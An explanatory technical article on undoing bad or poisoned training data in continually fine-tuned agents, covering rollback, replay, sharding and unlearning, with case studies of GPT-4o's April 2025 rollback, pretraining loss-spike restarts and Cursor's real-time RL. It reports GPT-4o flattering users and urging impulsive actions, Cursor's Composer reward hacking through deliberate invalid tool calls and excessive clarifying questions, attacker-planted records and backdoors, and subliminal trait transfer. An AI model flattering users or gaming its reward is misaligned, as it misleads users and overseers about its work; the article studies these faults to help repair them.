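# Removing bad data from a continually fine-tuned agent: rollback, sharded training and unlearning

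## What has to be undone when an agent learns by fine-tuning

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or querying a database, and reading the results. Most agents keep the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, from one task to the next. Some operators instead fine-tune their agent, training it further on records of its own work, and then deploy the new version. If some of those records turn out to be wrong, or an attacker has planted them, deleting them from storage does little. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trained model still holds the patterns it learned from them. The operator therefore has to change or replace the weights.

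### From experience to weights

An agent is fine-tuned on trajectories, each of which records its observations, actions and results on one task. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence of feedback and actions, $(f^1, a^1, f^2, a^2, \dots)$. The operator collects many trajectories and filters them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists filters that use fixed rules, a second model as judge, or the agent's own score. Some pipelines rewrite a faulty trajectory instead of dropping it. The operator then fine-tunes the agent on what remains and deploys the new version, which collects the next batch. Each round of fine-tuning is called an update. The company Cursor trains its coding agent on data from the agent's own use, and a round takes about five hours (Jackson,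 Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a small model attempt 1,000 planning puzzles of a given type, used a program to discard the failed attempts, and fine-tuned the model on the successes. After five rounds, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start. Each round also trained on the successes from all earlier rounds. *ESI* (2026), a system for robot agents, accumulates its training data in the same way, so in both systems a bad trajectory that the filter misses enters every later update. Corrêa and colleagues also kept only the shortest solution to each puzzle. If the checker wrongly accepted a short solution, it would replace a longer, correct one in the training set, and a proper repair would have to restore the correct solution.

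Records can also influence one another before training. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model writes down lessons from each trajectory while reading the lessons it drew from earlier ones, and training then moves the lessons into the weights. One misleading trajectory can therefore affect the lessons the model draws from later, sound ones.

Many operators leave the original model frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) summarizes the common LoRA design, in which a layer that used to compute $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$, and training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. Switching the adapter off restores the original model but also removes everything the agent has learned since. A single record is no easier to find in the adapter than in the full weights.

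Besides fine-tuning, an agent can learn from experience by keeping past attempts as text in its prompt, where an operator can easily delete any entry. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 109 tasks. The best prompt-based method raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. On these tasks, the weight updates, which are hard to undo, added 2.2 percentage points.

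### Why subtraction fails

In a simple example, a model has a single weight $w$, and each training record is a number $x$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is $w-x$. Each update subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight halfway to the record. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on an incorrect record, 8, followed by two correct ones, 2 and 4.

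| Update | Record | Gradient, with the bad record | Weight after | Gradient, without it | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (bad) | −8 | 4 | skipped | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | −3 | 2.5 |

The weight ends at 3.5 and should have ended at 2.5. If the operator logged every change and now subtracts the +4 that the bad record caused, the result is −0.5, three times as far from the right value as before. The subtraction overshoots because the later updates depended on the bad one. With the bad record, the training program computes record 2's gradient at weight 4 and moves the weight down. Without it, the program computes that gradient at weight 0 and moves the weight up. By the end, the two good updates had already removed three quarters of the error, so subtracting the full +4 removes that part twice. If the bad record had come last, subtracting its change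 would have given exactly 2.5.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, write out the same effect for models of any size. After two steps of training with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are approximately

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1 - \eta H_1 g_0),$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the gradients of the first and second record at the starting weights, and $H_1$ is the curvature of the loss on the second record, that is, how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. The terms $g_0$ and $g_1$ belong to one record each, so an operator can add one back and leave the other. The term $H_1 g_0$ belongs to both. With more steps these mixed terms multiply and nest inside one another, and they depend on the order of the records, which also affects how well approximate methods work later.

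The leftover influence is easy to compute in the toy model because the curvature is 1 everywhere, which gives $4 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 1$. In a neural network, the curvature is an enormous matrix that changes at every step. Thudi and colleagues calculated that computing just the largest mixed terms involving a given record takes at least as much computation as the training itself when the model trains on one record at a time. With batches of $b$ records, it takes about $1/b$ of that. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) concludes that an operator has no practical way to recover an earlier model without a saved copy.

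The toy model still understates contamination, the influence of bad records, because it gives both runs the same later records. Agents often train on on-policy data, which the same version of the model generated. An agent at weight 4 would have acted differently from an agent at weight 0 and produced different trajectories. Contamination therefore reaches later versions through both the weights and the data those weights helped produce.

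The second route can work alone. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted a trait, such as a mystical, effusive tone, in a small chat model and had it answer prompts. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, then repeated the cycle with the new model. No weights passed from one cycle to the next, yet with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 cycles. It rarely grew stronger, and did so reliably only when each cycle continued from the previous weights and trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The experiments used chat models answering questions about personal dilemmas, not agents whose work a program checks, but a filter that checks only for task success would probably let such a trait through.

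### The standard for a repair

The forget set is the training records whose influence the operator wants to remove, and the retain set is all the other training records. The clean reference model is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. In the toy example, this model is the weight 2.5. Every remedy is judged by how close its result is to the clean reference model.

For a real agent, the definition leaves some choices open. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) observes that the outcome of training depends on the order of the retained records, their grouping into batches, the random numbers and the learning-rate schedule, as well as on which records are retained. Leaving the places of the removed records empty therefore gives different weights from closing the gaps. The operator must also decide what to do with the trajectories the agent produced after learning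 from the bad data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests replaying the history without the unwanted event while holding other inputs fixed where feasible. This is usually the only result an operator can compute, since the alternative is to have the agent redo tasks that users finished long ago, but it keeps any contamination in the later trajectories.

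The reference also includes the optimizer state, which the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. For Adam, the usual algorithm for language models, this state consists of running averages of past gradients. These averages affect later steps, so two models with equal weights but different averages will diverge once training resumes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and a full checkpoint also holds the optimizer state. In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this state during a repair, using small simulated problems and L-BFGS, an algorithm that stores information about recent curvature. After recent records were deleted, correcting only the weights cut the initial error from 331 to 123, but the error summed over the following steps barely fell, from about 444,000 to 437,000. Repeating the affected stretch of training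 brought both to zero. Adam stores different information, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, though the mechanism should.

Exact removal is any procedure which guarantees by construction that the forget set had no part in producing the weights in use. It does not guarantee a good model. Discarding the whole adapter, for example, removes the bad records exactly, but also removes everything else the adapter learned. "Exact unlearning" in the research literature is a stricter standard. As Thudi and colleagues define it, the procedure must yield the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set.

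Approximate unlearning changes the current weights so that the model behaves roughly like the clean reference model, without guaranteeing an exact match. Researchers disagree about how to measure how close the two are. The distance between the repaired weights and the retrained ones is a natural measure, but an operator who has the retrained model no longer needs the repaired one. Tests that need less computation can mislead. On two image datasets, Thudi and colleagues compared that distance with a common privacy test, which estimates whether a record was in the training data, and found correlations of only −0.29 and −0.02.

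### Correction is not a privacy request

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, argue that repairing a model after bad data is a different problem. Removing wrong records should improve the model, whereas removing private but accurate ones usually makes it slightly worse. They therefore score a repair by the model's accuracy both on the inputs that the bad data affected and on everything else. Some privacy methods push the model towards random answers on the forgotten records, but an agent that acts at random on the affected tasks is still broken, even if it might pass a privacy audit. A faint statistical trace of a bad record does no harm if the agent now behaves correctly, and Bourtoule and colleagues say their own privacy guarantee is far stricter than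 repairing poisoning requires.

A person who asks for deletion says which records are theirs, but an operator who discovers bad data has usually found only some of it. The rest sits in the retain set, so retraining without the known bad records still includes the unknown ones. The resulting model, which privacy work treats as the gold standard, may therefore be as faulty as the one it replaces. Unlike a company answering a deletion request, the operator does not have to destroy the bad records and can use them to search for similar ones.

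Finally, because the agent keeps learning, the next update can undo a repair that looked complete if the bad trajectories are still in the accumulated training set or the optimizer state still reflects them.

### Three remedies, four questions

Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint and discards every later update. In the toy example, the operator returns to weight 0 and loses what the agent learned from records 2 and 4. In replay, the operator rolls back and then repeats the later training without the forget set, which brings the weight to 2.5.

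Sharded training prepares for later removals. The operator divides the data into shards, each with its own model or module, and combines their outputs when the agent is in use. The operator trains on each shard in portions called slices, saving a checkpoint before each one. When a record proves bad, the operator retrains only its shard, starting from the checkpoint saved before the slice that held the record.

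Approximate unlearning starts from the current weights. Most methods train the model a little further on an objective that Xu and colleagues write as a weighted sum of a removal term, a term for performance on the retain set, and an optional penalty for moving far from the current weights. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the removal term reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set.

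Four questions make these remedies comparable from case to case.

1. What must the operator have stored beforehand? The answer ranges from nothing but the current weights and some examples of the bad data to full checkpoints and an exact log of the training run. Nobody can create a missing checkpoint after the fact.
2. What does the repair cost in compute? For replay this depends mostly on how much training came after the first bad record, and for shards on how many of them the bad records touched.
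3. Which good updates does it lose? An agent that has learned for weeks may be worth more with a small flaw than without those weeks.
4. What happens if the contamination began earlier than the operator thought? Suppose that in the toy example he blames record 2 and returns to the checkpoint saved just before it. That checkpoint holds the weight 4, which is further from the clean value than the 3.5 he was trying to repair.

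## OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025

Rollback is the simplest of the three remedies. OpenAI used it in April 2025, after an update caused GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to start flattering users. Unlike a continually fine-tuned agent, GPT-4o was a chat model that OpenAI trained in occasional large updates, not on records of its own tasks. But the update was trained partly on users' ratings of the model's answers, and OpenAI fixed the problem by rolling the model back without replay.

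### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

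Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day.

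The prompt change was a stopgap. OpenAI could make it within hours because it did not change the weights, but it relied on somebody describing the fault in words and on the model following the instruction. The rollback replaced the weights, so it also removed any faults in the update that nobody had noticed yet.

### What the update had combined

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training process separately and then combines them in one model. It starts with a base model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change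 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

On 2 May, a week after the rollout, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" of the cause. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but each may have contributed to the fault in combination. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings had probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Memory increased the flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

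The tests before launch could not show which change caused the sycophancy, because none of them measured it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A change that passed those tests could have caused the sycophancy alone or only in combination with others. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have needed a test for sycophancy and several retrained models, each with a different subset of the changes. The update contained more than three changes, so there were more than eight possible subsets.

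### What plain rollback offers and what it costs

OpenAI could roll back the model without first identifying the bad records, diagnosing the problem or doing any new training. It needed the weights of an earlier version and reason to believe that this version behaved acceptably.

OpenAI also knew how the old version behaved, because the public had already used it in a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model repaired by retraining or unlearning is a new model, and its operator has to test it before release. OpenAI's tests had just missed the fault it was trying to repair, so a new model would have been hard to trust that week.

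A plain rollback also removes every improvement in the update. The release notes for 25 April, quoted by the technology site BGR, listed better decisions about when to save a memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive way of guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the recent updates had "some very good parts".

A rollback also does not repair the training process. If OpenAI had trained the next version with the same reward signals in the same proportions, it would probably have produced the same fault. OpenAI's first statement said that the company was still testing fixes and was revising how it collected and used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) expected that fully fixing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to training. The ratings that users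 gave between 24 and 29 April are also a problem, because they often judged the flattering version's answers and would carry some of its influence into any later model trained on them.

The restored version may also have been flawed. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to BGR, but OpenAI removed only one. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) dates the previous update to 27 March and describes the model as feeling "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". OpenAI probably restored this version, though it did not name it. If so, Altman's remark implies that the flattery began with the March update, in a milder form. This is consistent with OpenAI's description of the restored model as more balanced. In the toy example, the checkpoint before record 2 was also already contaminated.

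The GPT-4o case is an imperfect guide to agents that learn continually, because the fault lay in how training scored the answers and there was no obvious forget set. A thumbs-up from a flattered user accurately records what that user liked. Deleting individual ratings would not have restored the balance between the reward signals, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's clean reference model should have been one trained without any ratings or one trained with the same ratings at a lower weight.

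The versions of GPT-4o also did not build on one another as a continually fine-tuned agent's do. OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024, and each involved new post-training, the stage that begins from the base model. By this description, the April version did not continue from the March version's weights. OpenAI lost one update by switching back, whereas an agent that continues from its latest weights loses every update after the restored checkpoint. At one update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's coding agent, that would be about 19 updates in the four days between the start of OpenAI's rollout and the start of its rollback.

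### Restart-and-skip in pretraining

In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, each step continues from the one before. Developers have rolled back pretraining runs for years, usually because of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error on its training data. Many later teams have cited the response described in Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that response. The PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. Each step uses one batch, so the skipped data extended some 100 to 400 batches past the start of the spike. *COPUS* (2026) also gives the figure of about 100 steps, but it reports roughly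 20 spikes, while the 2023 paper reports "dozens."

The PaLM team found that the skipped data was not bad in itself, although this procedure looks like replay with a forget set of a few hundred batches. According to Molybog and colleagues, the team later fed the skipped batches through the model and saw no spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the test a little differently, as training on the same batches from different checkpoints. On either account, the spike came from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the training run.

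Molybog and colleagues, who worked at Meta, trace that state to the optimizer. Adam moves the weights at step $t$ by the learning rate times

$$u_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They argue that $u_t$ can become large while pointing in a direction almost unrelated to the one that would reduce the loss. Because $m_t$ and $v_t$ depend on earlier batches, the same batch can be harmless at one point in training and harmful at another. Meta also skipped batches in its own run with 546 billion parameters, but the model recovered from most spikes without help, within about a dozen steps.

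Unlike PaLM's skipped batches, an agent trajectory that rewards a wrong action will probably teach that action from any checkpoint, so an operator who skips it cannot safely put it back later. Some pretraining data is also faulty in itself. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive text, including sequences that consisted of a single repeated token. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), long repeated sequences often accompanied spikes, but the same sequence could cause a spike in one data order and none after reshuffling. Removing such sequences throughout the data made spikes less frequent on average.

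Developers still roll back, and some have automated it, but the case for skipping data has weakened. Chen and colleagues trained small models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, at high learning rates to provoke loss spikes. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the earlier optimizer state only postponed the next one. When the loss of the 32-billion-parameter model Marin did not fully recover from a spike, its developers tried skipping the problem step, without success. They ended the spikes by adding a normalization step to the model's attention layers, keeping the existing weights and optimizer state.

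*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a milder variant used for the Ling models, in which the developers skip the affected update without rewinding and mix its data back into later batches at random. This is reasonable only if the data is sound. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollback alone was inadequate because it restored training for a while but did not stop spikes from recurring. DeepSeek therefore changed how its model routes text among its specialized sub-networks and suppressed extreme values inside the model. Some runs hardly need a remedy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in its entire training.

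*K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives the most detailed record of rollback among these reports. The training system did not respond to narrow loss spikes, which usually pass. It returned to the latest checkpoint only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a set window of steps and also exceeded a second, higher threshold. The team had seen that wide spikes sometimes harmed later performance on tasks.

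For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, the standard response was again to resume from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. The team went back further in 40 cases. The longest rollback, of 4,217 steps, discarded about 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2% of the first training phase.

One episode from that run shows why the latest checkpoint may not be early enough. The loss rose from roughly 0.9 to 18 around step 199,555, and training restarted from a checkpoint saved at step 199,500. Of ten such restarts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next few steps. The loss was normal when training resumed from the checkpoint, but the conditions for the spike were already in place. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the new run passed the same point without trouble. When more spikes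 followed later in the run, the team restarted it more than forty times from step 200,500 and got past that stretch only after going back to step 200,000.

*K2-Horizon* leaves it to an engineer to decide how far to roll back. The engineer can tell within minutes or hours whether a deeper rollback has worked by checking whether the loss spike returns. But bad trajectories may not raise an agent's training loss at all, so its operator may have to work out when the contamination occurred from the records themselves.

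## Cursor's coding agent, which trains on its own use

Pretraining text doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so a team that rolls back can train on the same data again. But when an agent trains on its own work, each version produces the data for the next. Composer, the coding agent that writes and edits code in Cursor's editor, is a production example. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and later renamed the editor Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

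### A new version every five hours

Coding agents usually learn by reinforcement learning in simulated environments that imitate a programmer's computer. Jackson and colleagues, who described Cursor's method in March 2026, found the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions, a method it calls real-time RL. One round runs as follows:

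1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to the agent's work.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these sessions and turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and adjusts them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
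5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, and the next round begins.

At this pace, Cursor can release several versions a day. It measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many updates produced these gains, but a single five-hour update probably adds little. Going back one version would therefore lose very little improvement, while going back a month would discard about 144 updates.

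Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The open-source project RLinf describes a similar design in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, where a module beside a code-completion service receives requests, responses and users' decisions to accept or reject, and sends back new weights.

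Federico Cassano led the research on the next model, Composer 2. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he said Cursor was still updating the live model every few hours and was trying to shorten the interval. He expected to lengthen it again as the agent took on longer tasks. Each version would then contain more experience, so going back one version would discard more of it.

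The interview also includes figures for estimating how much storage old versions would need. A full snapshot of Composer 2's weights takes up one terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, explained that successive snapshots differ so little that a file of the differences can be about 20 times smaller. The receiving computers can rebuild the new weights exactly from this file. At one update every five hours, a year of full snapshots would fill about 1,750 terabytes, and a year of difference files about 90. The lower figure may be too low, because Dzhulgakov was describing short steps in simulated training, whereas the steps in real-time RL are very large. Neither figure includes the optimizer state.

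### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor's speed keeps its data on-policy or nearly so, and the mathematics of this kind of reinforcement learning depends on that. For a model with weights $\theta$ that takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, the direction that raises the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

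where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes that action. Training thus makes an action more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over actions that the current model chooses. Once an update has changed the weights, the logged actions come from a different model, and the formula no longer holds for them. Such data is called off-policy.

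Jackson and colleagues also give a practical reason for using fresh data. Even with it, the signal from users is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Off-policy data would make this harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps. The drawback of fresh data, as Cassano explained, is that Cursor's processors sit idle while users produce the next batch.

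### Two faults that the reward trained in

Composer learned two faults from real-time RL. Jackson and colleagues describe both as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

One fault involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an example with an invalid call is discarded and doesn't affect training. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely, and invalid calls become a growing share of what the agent does. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and scoring them as negative examples.

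The other fault was that Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward over code it had not written. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged asking too many. The agent's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

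Both faults arose from an option that carried no penalty. Tab's reward deliberately includes such an option. In its simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0, so Tab earns more on average by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. This is the right behavior for a model that interrupts people as they type.

In both cases, Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor corrected the reward. They do not mention a rollback.

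Deleting records would not have fixed either fault. The broken calls did harm because Cursor had left them out of training, and the sessions with needless questions were accurate records of what happened. The clean reference model would have to be trained on the same sessions with different scores, much as with the users' ratings of GPT-4o. Continuing to train with a corrected reward can work well against such faults, because each new occurrence gives training another example to penalize. It is less promising against a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker has tied to a rare input, because ordinary use produces few examples of it.

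### How bad data spreads through the agent's own output

False rewards are harder to spot in live use than in simulation. A simulated environment can run the same task 16 or 128 times, as Dzhulgakov noted, and a reward that does not fit the others stands out. But a real user gives the agent only one attempt. That attempt can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Cursor noted when it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, so one false reward for the whole attempt can strengthen many actions that had nothing to do with the outcome.

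Once bad data has changed the agent's weights, the next batch of training data can carry the contamination forward even if every record in it looks sound. Suppose an attacker's records teach a coding agent to prefer an outdated software library. Many sessions in the next batch then use that library. In each one the code runs and the user accepts it, so checking sessions individually finds nothing wrong. The problem is that the library appears too often, and only a comparison with an uncontaminated agent would show this.

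We can add this effect to the toy model from the first section. Suppose the agent now generates the second and third records itself, and each record is off by half the error in the agent's weight at that moment. In the clean run, their values are still 2 and 4. After the bad record, the weight is 4 instead of 0, so the next record is 4 instead of 2. Each cell below gives the record and the weight after training on it.

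| Update | Clean run | Run with the bad record | Replay of the logged records without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skipped → 0 | 8 → 4 | skipped → 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| 3 | 4 → 2.5 | 5.5 → 4.75 | 5.5 → 3.75 |

The run with the bad record ends 2.25 above the clean value, compared with only 1 above in the first section, where the later records did not depend on the agent. A filter that rejected every record greater than 6 would have removed the 8 but kept the 4 and the 5.5.

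More generally, let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $c$ the share of the weight's error that passes into each new record. Every update then multiplies the error by $1 - \eta(1-c)$. If $c$ is 0, good data shrinks the error as before. If $c$ is 1, the error stays the same, and if $c$ is greater than 1, it grows.

Roe and colleagues saw traits grow reliably only when the weights carried over between training cycles, as they do in Cursor's loop, and some of those models ended up expressing a trait to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model and trained on documents written by earlier models, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. The experiment with carried-over weights assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers. Jackson and colleagues expect pushback from real users to expose cheating, because people trying to get work done do not forgive an agent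 that only appears to succeed, but users can push back only against faults they notice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the library example, the contamination is at least visible in the data as a whole. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the design. A "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes answers in the wrong format, which made up 23% to 38% of the total in these experiments. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student about its favorite animal, it tends to name the teacher's. Traits also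 passed through computer code and written reasoning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving copy of itself.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave alike. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes more recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Successive versions of a continually fine-tuned agent share a base model, since each starts from the weights of the last. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the student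 to imitate the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss function.

Researchers have partly explained how a trait passes from teacher to student. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. The transfer also depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect, but an operator can find them only by already knowing which trait to look for.

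It is uncertain whether subliminal learning would affect Composer. Nief and colleagues obtained the 50.4% figure with a LoRA adapter of rank 32 (the width of its two thin matrices). At rank 256 the figure fell to 22.0%, and when they trained all the weights, as Cursor does, the effect disappeared. According to Vo and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found reliable transfer only with low-rank training, but treats this as part of the mechanism rather than an artifact. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The risk is best established for agents that learn through small adapters. Contamination through visible behavior does not depend on subliminal learning and can affect agents trained either way.

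Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives a longer chain. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated. That copy generated numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The teachers named owls in all their answers, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never named them in 300 answers. These rates may overstate what a typical teacher would pass on, because they come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the filter let most of their data through. Each generation also started from the base model, so the experiment did not test what happens when the weights carry over.

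An operator who checks later versions for the original fault could easily miss such a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still showed the teacher's influence on every question. In tests by Nief and colleagues, removing the system prompt used in training likewise cut the wolf's share from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 colors as traits, found that a student can also acquire a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. For agents with adapters, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a partial remedy, a method that identifies acquired traits from the adapter itself, without access to the training data.

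### What to do with the later data

At Cursor's pace, an operator who discovers bad records two weeks late has made about 67 further updates. After restoring a checkpoint from before the bad records, the operator must decide whether to reuse the sessions logged after that checkpoint.

In the toy example, replaying the later records brings the weight to 3.75, which is 1.25 above the clean value of 2.5 but closer to it than the unrepaired 4.75. Discarding the later records removes the contamination, but also everything the agent learned from them, leaving the weight at 0, which is 2.5 below the clean value. Replay is the better choice here, but it would end further from the clean value than discarding everything if each new record took on more than about 87% of the weight's error instead of 50%.

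The restored agent also did not produce the later sessions, so they are off-policy for it. An operator can correct for this by weighting each session by how likely the restored agent is to produce it, relative to the version that did. The weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the restored agent gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the logged version did, the session gets a weight of about 21,000. Course material from Harvard CS 2824 notes this compounding and calls it wasteful to delete stale data, but also cites an experiment in which training on data 256 steps old brought gains at first and then a sharp collapse. It describes a method, OAPL, that accepts old data and penalizes the model for moving away from the version that generated it. In a repair, the contaminated version generated the data, so the penalty would pull the restored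 agent back towards the fault.

Discarding the later sessions is less of a setback for an agent with heavy traffic. Cursor's users produce billions of tokens per round, and the restored version can gather fresh on-policy data as soon as it is back in use. An agent that handles a few hundred tasks a week might need months to replace the discarded data.

The choice also depends on which records the operator puts in the forget set. The narrowest set, containing only the bad records, loses the least good data, but in the toy example it leaves the 4 and the 5.5 in the retain set.

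A wider forget set adds everything the agent generated after it first trained on the bad records. The operator can identify this data easily if each trajectory is labeled with the version number of the agent that produced it. However, much of this data is sound. A compiler's error message or a file that a user wrote is just as accurate in a session with a contaminated agent, and many sessions will have involved tasks that the bad records never affected.

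The widest forget set also includes everything derived from the bad records or from the agent's later output. This covers lessons a model wrote down from those sessions, trajectories another program rewrote, reward models trained on them, and any other agent that trained on them. Cursor said in May 2026 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' combined data. If a model like that trains on contaminated trajectories, rolling back the agent that produced them does not repair the larger model.

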